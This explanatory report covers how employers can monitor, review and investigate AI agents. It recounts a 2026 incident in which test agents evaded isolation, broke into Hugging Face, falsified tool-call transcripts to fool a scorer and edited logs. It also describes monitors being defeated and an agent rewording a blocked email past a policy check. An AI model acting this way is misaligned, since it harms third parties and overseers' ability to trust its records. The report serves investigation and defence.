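Half of the statistical program's alerts were false alarms, even though these figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the test were false successes. If only five runs in 10,000 were bad, a reviewer checking the top 10% would have to read 1,000 runs to find three or four bad ones.

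*trajectory-judge* points out that a reviewer model cannot detect some faults from the agent's final reply alone, because they do not change it. For example, an agent might write a faultless customer email but open forty files to do it. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, giving reviewer models full access to what the agent wrote improves their performance further.

In an early METR test, an agent attempted a second task alongside its assigned one, and another model had to detect the second task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reports that the relative strength of the two models affected detection, so an employer that upgrades its agent should retest the model that monitors it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found no convincing link between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor, though it used a small set of tasks.

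### Duties left undone

Suppose the agent exports customer records to a temporary file while drafting the email and never deletes the file. Every step in the log may be permitted. The fault is the missing deletion, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing that the agent should have deleted the file.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such a missing safety step an unfulfilled obligation. They collected 240 coding-agent runs, half of which had at least one unfulfilled obligation, and asked 14 existing models to list what was missing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the unfulfilled obligations. No model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had them.

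Three models built to detect unsafe content or actions did even worse, finding at most 5.6% of the duties. One of them, Llama Guard 3, reported no missing duties in any run, so it raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly reported missing duties in 21% of clean runs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 2,100 false alarms. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised false alarms on 4% of clean runs but found only 32% of the duties. The clean runs came from the same risky tasks as the faulty ones, so ordinary office work might produce fewer false alarms.

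The models missed more omissions when the agent kept working longer after a duty arose. Across five models, average recall fell from 43% when at most four actions followed the duty to 25% when more than sixteen did. It also fell from 58% for runs with one missing duty to 24% for runs with five. Omissions are therefore harder to find when an agent does several tasks in one long run.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because people can disagree about what an agent should have done. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the lists of duties, and two experienced engineers corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list in 82% of cases before they discussed their differences and discarded ambiguous cases.

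Feng and colleagues got better results by training a small model on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.5% of the duties. They then used it to tell a coding agent what was missing when the agent first tried to finish. This raised the share of 186 tasks that the agent completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

When a company can state a duty precisely, it can use a fixed rule instead. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes software that applies such rules to assistants in cars. Before the assistant acts, the software works out how the proposed actions would change the car's state and which rules the new state would break. It then lists the actions needed to comply, except those the assistant has already taken or proposed.

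An employer could write a similar rule that no exported customer file may remain when a run ends. If the log showed that the agent had created such a file but not deleted it, the software would add the deletion to the list. This works only if someone has written the duty down and the log records both file creation and deletion.

### People who approve and review many actions

Asking a person to approve each risky action can quickly create a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 workers share the 10,000 runs, and each run asks for one approval that takes 30 seconds to read properly. Each worker then spends five minutes a day on ten approvals. If the agent asks ten times per run, each worker has 100 approvals and 50 minutes of reading a day, and few people will read the last request as carefully as the first.

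Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time, and that showing them a permission request doesn't ensure that they understand it. Experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have stopped approving every step and supervised the run more closely instead. That could be sensible for work they can undo, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

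Some people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to fatigue, since a session could otherwise involve hundreds of requests. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request might show a short command but not which files it would change.

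Careful reviewers can also change their habits over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviews took 3.5 times as long, which the researchers interpret as more time in the queue and less time inspecting the code.

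The researchers considered several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Approvals also rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, which makes better AI models a less likely cause. But reviewers may have learned which tasks to give the agents, so the rising approval rate does not prove that they let more faults through.

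An employer can test approvals by telling staff that test cases will sometimes appear, then inserting drafts that disclose invented customer data and counting how many the approvers reject. If the log records when each request appeared and when the person answered, it can also show approvals given too quickly for the person to have read the draft, such as a page-long email approved in one second. If either check shows careless approvals, the employer should first reduce the number of requests and make each one clearer, because the fault is more likely to lie in the design than in the person.

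For the customer email, a useful request would show the recipient, the full text and the data the email discloses. It would also show that the policy check blocked an earlier draft, and mark what the agent changed.

### What AI companies have found in their own agents

Companies that build AI models also use agents for their own work, including safety research and model training. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how these companies check that work afterwards. Reviewer models flag transcripts, and people then examine them. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about such monitoring.

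Both companies test their reviewer models with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain harmful actions. GovAI argues that outsiders still cannot judge how well the monitoring works. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because the monitor could miss everything subtler and still flag all of those transcripts.

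Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts reach a person. Later filters can discard some of them, and the losses compound at each stage. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks, a filter passes on 70% of those, and human reviewers escalate 75% of what they receive, the whole process catches only 42% of attacks.

GovAI wants companies to publish the share of agent activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share those reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. An employer could ask its monitoring vendor for these figures or measure them itself. If only five bad runs occur a day, an employer sampling ordinary runs would need months to estimate how many its detector misses. If it instead plants 50 harmless test runs and 40 of them reach the right person, it can estimate the detection rate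 at 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. The estimate is useful only if the planted runs resemble real failures.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. The law firm Akerman notes that METR saw none of the four companies require human review in all cases.

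According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher who took the place of an AI model inside Anthropic defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This supports recording an agent's working text as well as its actions.

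METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of the companies' models and 24 in public documents, while companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's share may be larger simply because it published more detail.

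The 44 cases can't be turned into a failure rate. METR chose the 18 test cases because they were interesting, from a larger group that included more than 100 cheating solutions, and nobody counted how many runs the public cases came from.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it.

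That conclusion is encouraging, but the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. An agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear on it. METR acknowledges it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could withdraw without explanation and redact private information. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

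A company may discover an incident too late to limit the damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in July 2026 to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The models had carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. At that rate, an alert that took half an hour to reach someone would have arrived after nearly 150 more actions.

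## Reconstructing an incident from the records

When a complaint or an alert turns out to be serious, somebody has to work out what the agent did and why it caused harm. The order of the work matters, because an investigator who begins by looking for someone to blame may find that a log has expired in the meantime. A workable order is:

1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
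2. Build a timeline.
3. Compare the timeline with records that the agent could not have changed.
4. Find the step that caused the harm.
5. Test that explanation against the alternatives.
6. Decide who was responsible.

### The customer email

The complaint about the customer email arrives after only a day, so the records should still exist. The investigator should stop any automatic deletion and copy the trace, both drafts, the approval and the mail server's entry. The investigator should also copy the customer's file as it stood that day, the model version, the standing instructions and the rules in the policy check. An engineer may tighten those rules that afternoon, and without a copy of the old ones nobody will be able to find out why the second draft passed. If the agent relied on saved notes, the investigator should also copy the records of the runs that produced them. Shah and Kathrotia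 recommend keeping a note's history for as long as the note exists.

The timeline combines entries from several systems. With invented times, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Worker gives the agent the task | Agent product |
| 14:03 | Agent opens the customer's file | Database access log |
| 14:05 | Policy check blocks draft A | Policy software |
| 14:06 | Agent submits draft B | Tool gateway |
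| 14:09 | Manager approves draft B | Approval record |
| 14:10 | Mail server sends the email | Mail server |
| 10:30 next day | Recipient complains | Complaints inbox |

Clocks in different systems rarely agree exactly. If the mail server's clock ran two minutes slow, the email would seem to have left before the manager approved it. Comparing the timestamps of an event that appears in two logs, such as the gateway handing the email to the mail server, shows how far apart the clocks are.

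Next, the investigator compares the mail server's copy of the email word for word with the draft that the manager approved, and checks the look-ups in the trace against the database's access log. If the sent text differs from the approved text, the manager's approval did not cover the email that went out.

The step that caused the disclosure is the earliest one that would have prevented it had it gone differently. To test whether the retry was that step, an investigator can resubmit draft A to the old policy check one sentence at a time and see which sentence triggers the block. Suppose it is a sentence with an account number. If draft B contains the same number written out in words, and the recipient complained about the number, the rewording got the disclosure past the check. If the recipient complained about something else, such as a remark that the customer was behind on payments, the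 check had no rule against that remark. It would have gone out even if draft A had passed, so the retry did not cause the disclosure.

A good explanation also predicts something the investigator has not yet looked at. If the agent habitually rewords blocked text, other traces from that month should show blocks followed by successful retries. The investigator can also rerun the task repeatedly from the moment of the block, as in the earlier test for urgency, to see how often the agent rewords the text.

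### How well software finds the causing step

Researchers have tried to automate this search, which they call failure attribution. Shah and Kathrotia cite two benchmarks from 2025. Who&When is a collection of failure logs from systems in which several agents work together. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods on it, and the best identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. TRAIL is a set of traces in which people had marked the errors. Even models that could read very long texts performed poorly at finding those errors.

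These results are old for this field, and current models would probably do better. Exact-step scoring also counts an answer that is one step off as wrong, even though that answer would be good enough for an investigator who reads the surrounding entries anyway.

Errors still often become visible long after they occur. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which researchers planted faults in chains of agents. The faults spread further in deeper chains, and when agents simply retried, they repeated the same error. An investigator may find the same mistake ten times in a log and have to work out where it began. Summaries make this harder, because a careless paraphrase can be stored as a "fact" that agents treat as true in later runs.

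A reviewer model can score poorly because it reads logs badly or because the log lacks the answer, for example when entries have no source labels. An employer has little influence over how well the next model reads logs, but it can decide what its own log contains. It can also ask the model for several candidate steps instead of one and have a person test each, as in the email case.

### An investigation with 1,300 transcripts

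The best public account of a large reconstruction covers the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI over three visits. They covered about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about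 700 had joined the attack.

Few employers will face anything similar, but the investigators had problems at nearly every step of the procedure above and are unusually frank about them.

#### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a natural way to begin but risky, because such a search finds what the searcher already expects.

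On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the selection of transcripts was. They took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Most of those transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators again traced 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93, the likely source of another six, and nothing for one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because restarts had wiped some passages and some transcripts ended early.

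The sample doesn't quite support "well over 95%", because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. The test also can't detect agents that never wrote on the board. It is still a good test, and an employer could easily copy it by taking a random 100 of the emails that the mail server shows its agents sent and looking for the run that sent each one.

The extra visits changed the findings. Only on the third did the investigators discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

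#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

The method was tested by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tended to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy in stretches without any.

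Errors of this size hardly matter for a chart of activity per hour, but they matter a good deal for working out who did something first. Some agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose version of it spread, but the investigators could not rule out that their reconstructed times were wrong.

#### A reviewer that believed what it read

Reading everything by hand was impractical because many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. At 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 30 years to read them.

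Hugging Face also considered it impractical to reconstruct the agents' actions by hand, partly because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. SC Media reported that OpenAI was using AI to help go through more than seven billion logs.

Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

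A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often credulously adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewer's write-up did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another reviewing agent to look again, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

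So a second opinion from the same kind of reviewer gave no protection. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have made fewer errors and written a more useful analysis. They also say that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. How an employer should review the records depends on their length. Someone can read the entire trace of the customer email in an afternoon, and should. If the records are too long for that, the reviewer model should cite the exact entries behind each claim for a person to read. It also seems wise to use a reviewer model from a different family than the agent under investigation.

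#### Transcripts that did not match what ran

The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, that an agent had falsified a tool call, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. They also could not rule out falsification skilled enough to leave no trace. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to find moderately skilled attempts too, and they found none.

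The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks properly, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The motive makes little difference to anyone who relies on the transcript.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files in their own workspace. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately, and the investigators found no agent that had changed an earlier transcript entry. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach therefore protected them from later edits. Neither this nor a hash chain could help when the agent controlled the program that reported the result, because the entry was false from the start. In that case, the investigator needs a record from the system the agent acted on.

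#### What OpenAI restricted, and what nobody established

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut that model down and closed it to its own researchers as well.

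OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the published report paraphrases many passages. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cases they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the credits. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission deserves some weight.

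Several questions remained open even within the agreed period. The investigators do not know why a large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that the reviewer had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. They also don't know what the agents did, if anything, with the administrator access to OpenAI's package store that they gained on 13 July. Somebody or something could also have altered messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained further control over the system that held it. The investigators considered this unlikely but could not rule it out.

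Motives are even harder to reconstruct. A reviewing agent examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions to their tasks; many received both labels. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Similarly, *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, which draws on publicly available traces, cautions that its conclusions about motives, and about which agents did what, rest on weaker evidence than its other conclusions.

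### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see it beforehand and did not check its claims. Its most useful part for this purpose is the sequence of warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
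| 5 July | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the package store; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to further activity by its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face incident |

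OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board. So a log can contain a warning, and someone can even read it, without it reaching anyone who understands it.

The connection on 20 July shows why it helps to check against outside records, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have established it as firmly from its own logs. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own incident. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

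The two reports differ in some details. OpenAI says an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues report two working credentials. Both may be right if only two of the 14 worked when the agent tried them, but OpenAI also says the agent confirmed that the accounts could make changes. An investigator who found such a difference between two logs would need to check the entries behind each number.

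OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But they had agreed not to assess this, so the claim has not been independently confirmed.

There is even less outside evidence for June. When OpenAI took the old package store offline, it kept that store's storage and started a new store without the old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change, so the account of the earlier break-in relies almost entirely on what OpenAI reported.

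### A recorded command does not prove an effect

In September 2026, researchers from the startup Parse and several other organisations published a large collection of traces that the agents had left on the open internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, dated 25 September, describes more than 80,000 pieces of code and other material that the researchers reassembled from almost a million shortened links. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found in its own investigation, although it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for over two months.

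The match is strong evidence that the collection is genuine, but much weaker evidence about what each script achieved. The researchers describe the material as scripts that agents "tried to run". DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* says it is unclear whether the attempts succeeded, and Infobae's *Ataque de IA a Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the findings do not establish how many did.

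The traces show agents trying to pass CAPTCHAs so they could open new accounts at Hugging Face. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not observed any of these attempts succeed, but someone who read only the scripts might conclude that the agents had opened accounts.

In the other example, by contrast, Swarm traces states that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack, where staff exchange messages, while DT Next writes only that they attempted to search it and download messages. OpenAI's report confirms that agents accessed Hugging Face's messaging platform, presumably the same Slack. This supports the claim that agents got in, but not any claim about which messages they read or copied.

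Different records support different conclusions:

| Record | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A script or request that the agent wrote | The agent prepared or attempted the action |
| A result returned to the agent | The tool reported success, unless the agent tampered with the result |
| An entry in the log of the system acted upon | The action took effect there |
| A copy of the data in another place | The data left the system |

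SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security firm, describes two public stores that an agent used during the break-in. The firm listed 544 items and retrieved 510, including command output and largely intact files taken from Hugging Face. These items show what agents obtained as well as what they tried. But the uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, so the collection can't be treated as a summary of the whole campaign.

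Even a confirmed effect may not cause harm. OpenAI found that its agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in its package store with one of their own, but found no evidence that any other task had run it.

If the complaint about the customer email had concerned an attachment, the investigator would have to check that the attachment was also sent. A log may record the request to attach a file even when the mail server removed the file for being too large.

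### Incidents that come to light months later

Evidence of an incident can surface months later, so a complaint on the following day is close to the best case. On 23 September 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), based on the public records of a website that scans links for security threats. The paper reports agent activity going back to at least 6 March, long before the Hugging Face attack, and three attempts to hack providers of public data. The targets included the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body, on 20 and 21 June.

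Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. DT Next reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents targeted the institute's website. OpenAI's account of the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack begins on 8 May. The outside records start about two months earlier, though some of that activity may not be OpenAI's.

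About three months passed between the attempt on the Australian website and the publication. On 20 July, a log with Microsoft's default 30-day retention would have lost the first entries about the attempt. An organisation that learned of the attempt only in September would have to rely on whatever the agent's operator and third parties had kept. OpenAI expects verifying the many cases and notifying those affected to take months.

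A company that sends out unverified warnings will alarm people for nothing and may name the wrong culprit. But if it waits for certainty, the recipient may no longer have the records that could provide it. The events of 20 July suggest that a company can usefully make contact before it is certain. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before it knew how they were connected to the incident, and Hugging Face's reply supplied the missing information. An early message can simply say which account may have been involved and on which dates, and ask the recipient to keep its logs.

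If an agent inside a company may have disclosed a customer's data, the investigator should ask the people who run the mail server and the database on the first day to stop deleting entries, even though the complaint may prove unfounded.

### Cause and responsibility

Finding the step that caused the harm does not settle who should be held responsible for it. The Hugging Face attack had many causes. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve as intended, which its makers had not planned, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and it started tens of thousands of agents at once and gave them a shared package store. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own software had flaws.

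If any of these had been different, the attack might have failed or taken another course. This does not mean that everyone on the list is to blame. A user who carelessly exposed a password contributed to the break-in, but did not decide to run the agents and could not have stopped them.

Looking for a single step that caused the incident also fails when several agents can do the same thing. At least three agents had falsified tool calls before the one whose method spread through the group. If that agent had not found its method, another quite possibly would have. An investigator who asks whether the harm would have happened without each step may then answer "yes" every time and wrongly conclude that nothing caused it. It is better to look for a condition that all the routes had in common, such as the shared package store.

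The argument that nobody can be responsible for what a large group of agents does is weak at every step. Its premises are that a person is responsible only for harm he or she could foresee and prevent, and that no individual could foresee or prevent what 700 agents did together.

- The opening premise is too narrow. People commonly hold an employer answerable for what its staff do at work, even if no manager foresaw the particular act. An organisation that chooses to run agents and benefits from their work is in a similar position.
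- The claim about foresight confuses the details with the risk. Nobody at OpenAI needed to predict an attack on Hugging Face to see that agents with forbidden internet access were dangerous, and staff had noticed such access in May. They also had the power to stop the tests.
- The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Perhaps no single person knew enough to act, because one team had seen the message board and another decided about alerts. The organisation had still divided the knowledge in that way, and it could have arranged things differently.

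None of this shows that the people on call on 27 June behaved badly. Whether they did depends on what they could see at the time, what their instructions were, and whether they had the authority to stop an expensive test. A timeline written in August makes the warning look much clearer than it could have looked in June. To judge them fairly, the investigator should reconstruct what was on each person's screen when they made their decision, and leave out everything that emerged later.

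Suppose the records in the email case show that the agent's rewording got the account number past the policy check. The agent is then part of the cause, but the company can't usefully hold it responsible. The worker set an ordinary task and may never have known about the block. The manager approved the text, and should bear a good share of the responsibility if the approval screen clearly showed the account number and the earlier block. If the screen showed only the second draft, with no sign of the block, much of that share belongs to whoever designed the screen and whoever allowed the agent to retry without asking, even though the approval record would name only the manager.

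## What agent records reveal about workers

The records that let an investigator reconstruct the customer email also show that the worker typed the request and that the manager approved the second draft within three minutes of the agent submitting it. Any log detailed enough to explain what an agent did will also contain a good deal about how the people working with it spent their day.

Some personal information gets into the log by accident. People ask an agent personal questions because the window is already open. A worker who gives an agent access to a folder may forget that it contains an old sick note. Some agents work from screenshots, and a stored one can include a message from a doctor or a spouse. The log also holds the words of colleagues and customers who have never used the agent.

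### One day in the log

Suppose the company has turned on logging of prompts and replies. The table below adds invented entries to the log for the day of the customer email.

| Time | Entry | What it supports | What a manager might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | Worker asks for a summary of overnight emails | Somebody was using the worker's account | The worker started late (an hour of phone calls came first) |
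| 10:20 | Worker corrects the summary three times | The worker was not satisfied with it | The worker is bad at using AI (the summary was wrong) |
| 11:25 | Worker asks how long people need to recover from a knee operation | The worker wanted to know | The worker will soon be off sick (the patient is a parent) |
| 12:50 | Worker asks for help with a job application | Somebody is applying for a job | The worker is leaving (the applicant is a daughter) |
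| 14:05–14:06 | Policy check blocks draft A and the agent submits draft B | The agent retried after a block | The worker tried to get around the rules |
| 14:10–17:30 | No entries | The worker did not use this agent | The worker did nothing all afternoon |
| 22:15 | Agent compiles a weekly report | A run took place | The worker was working late (the run was scheduled) |

Together, several weak clues can look like a strong case. For example, a manager who sees a question about surgery, a job application and an afternoon with little activity in an agent's logs might conclude that the worker is ill, unhappy and about to leave. But if each of these three guesses has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 22% of the time.

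A correct guess can do as much damage. If the worker is waiting for an operation, the manager now knows something the worker chose not to tell anyone at the company. The manager may try to ignore it when deciding on a promotion, but the worker has no way to check.

### Security, performance and training

Employers can use the same log entry for quite different purposes. Suppose a worker reads an early draft of a customer email and types, "No, take the account number out."

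A security team can see from this that the number was in the draft and that the worker noticed it. A manager judging performance might count it as a sign of care, or as one more correction from someone who can't write a clear request. A team that trains AI models can use it as an example of a mistake with a person's correction attached. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that he wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

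The three uses also require different amounts of information about people. A security team can usually work without names until something looks wrong, but a manager who rates staff needs a name on every entry from the start. Training requires a lot of text but mostly doesn't require the writers' names.

Employers have sensible reasons for all three. A company that can't connect an agent's action to a person can't properly investigate a disclosure. Companies also need to control their spending. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens. A company that has paid for tools also has reason to find out whether anyone uses them. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people will not change how they work without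 an incentive.

Employers can collect agent records for one purpose and later use them for another, which is a problem for workers. A log kept to investigate security incidents already contains most of what a manager would need to rank staff, and a company policy may be the only thing preventing the manager from using it that way.

### Firms that track how much staff use AI

Several large firms have begun to use such records to judge performance. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* reports that the accounting firm already tracked staff use of AI with data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Staff would also have to show in their 2026 reviews how well they had met the firm's AI objectives. Niale Cleobury, KPMG's global AI workforce lead, said that everyone from leaders to junior staff was responsible for bringing AI into their work.

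In February 2026, the consultancy Accenture started collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to AI tools. An internal email called use of its main tools "a visible input to talent discussions", according to The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage*. At JPMorgan Chase, internal systems classify engineers by how much they use AI, with labels such as "light user" and "heavy user". AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026), citing Business Insider, says this classification may influence performance reviews.

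Staff can also build rankings themselves. An employee at Meta made a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" using data on the token use of the company's more than 85,000 employees. It displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user accounted for 281 billion. The top user's tokens would have cost over $1.4 million at the lowest price for the Claude model Munis used for comparison. The employee who made the leaderboard took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta has a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

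Amazon's version, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's platform for developers. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Mediaweek said a group of employees had created the ranking to raise awareness of how AI can speed up work. If that is right, neither ranking began with a decision by senior managers. Both required only usage records that ordinary staff could access.

### Whether the counts measure anyone's contribution

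A token count measures how much text a model has processed, which is a poor guide to what a worker has achieved. Suppose two workers each send ten customer emails. One writes clear requests and gets a usable draft on the first attempt, using 20,000 tokens per email and 200,000 in total. The other writes vague requests and needs four attempts per email, using 800,000 in total. Ranking them by tokens would put the second worker first, even though both sent ten emails.

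In the customer email case, the blocked draft and the retry would both have raised the worker's score. If the retry caused the disclosure, the worker would have moved up the ranking because of the step that led to the complaint.

Reversing the ranking would not help, because a low count also has several possible causes. The worker may be efficient, may dislike the agent, or may spend the day on problems that an agent can't solve. The log also leaves out phone calls, advice to colleagues and sound decisions not to send a draft. Even where the agent did most of the work, the worker may have contributed by reading the draft carefully, and the log shows little of that beyond the time between draft and approval.

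Bosworth, by contrast, said that Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive as a result. This is one executive's estimate about one person, at a company that has invested heavily in AI. A company's best engineer may also get more out of each token than colleagues would, so the example is no reason to expect the same gain from others who spend as much.

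#### What happens when the count becomes a target

Workers who know how they are measured can change the result without changing their work. Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Token use may roughly indicate who has found a use for an agent, but once a company ranks workers by it, it also indicates who wants to look busy.

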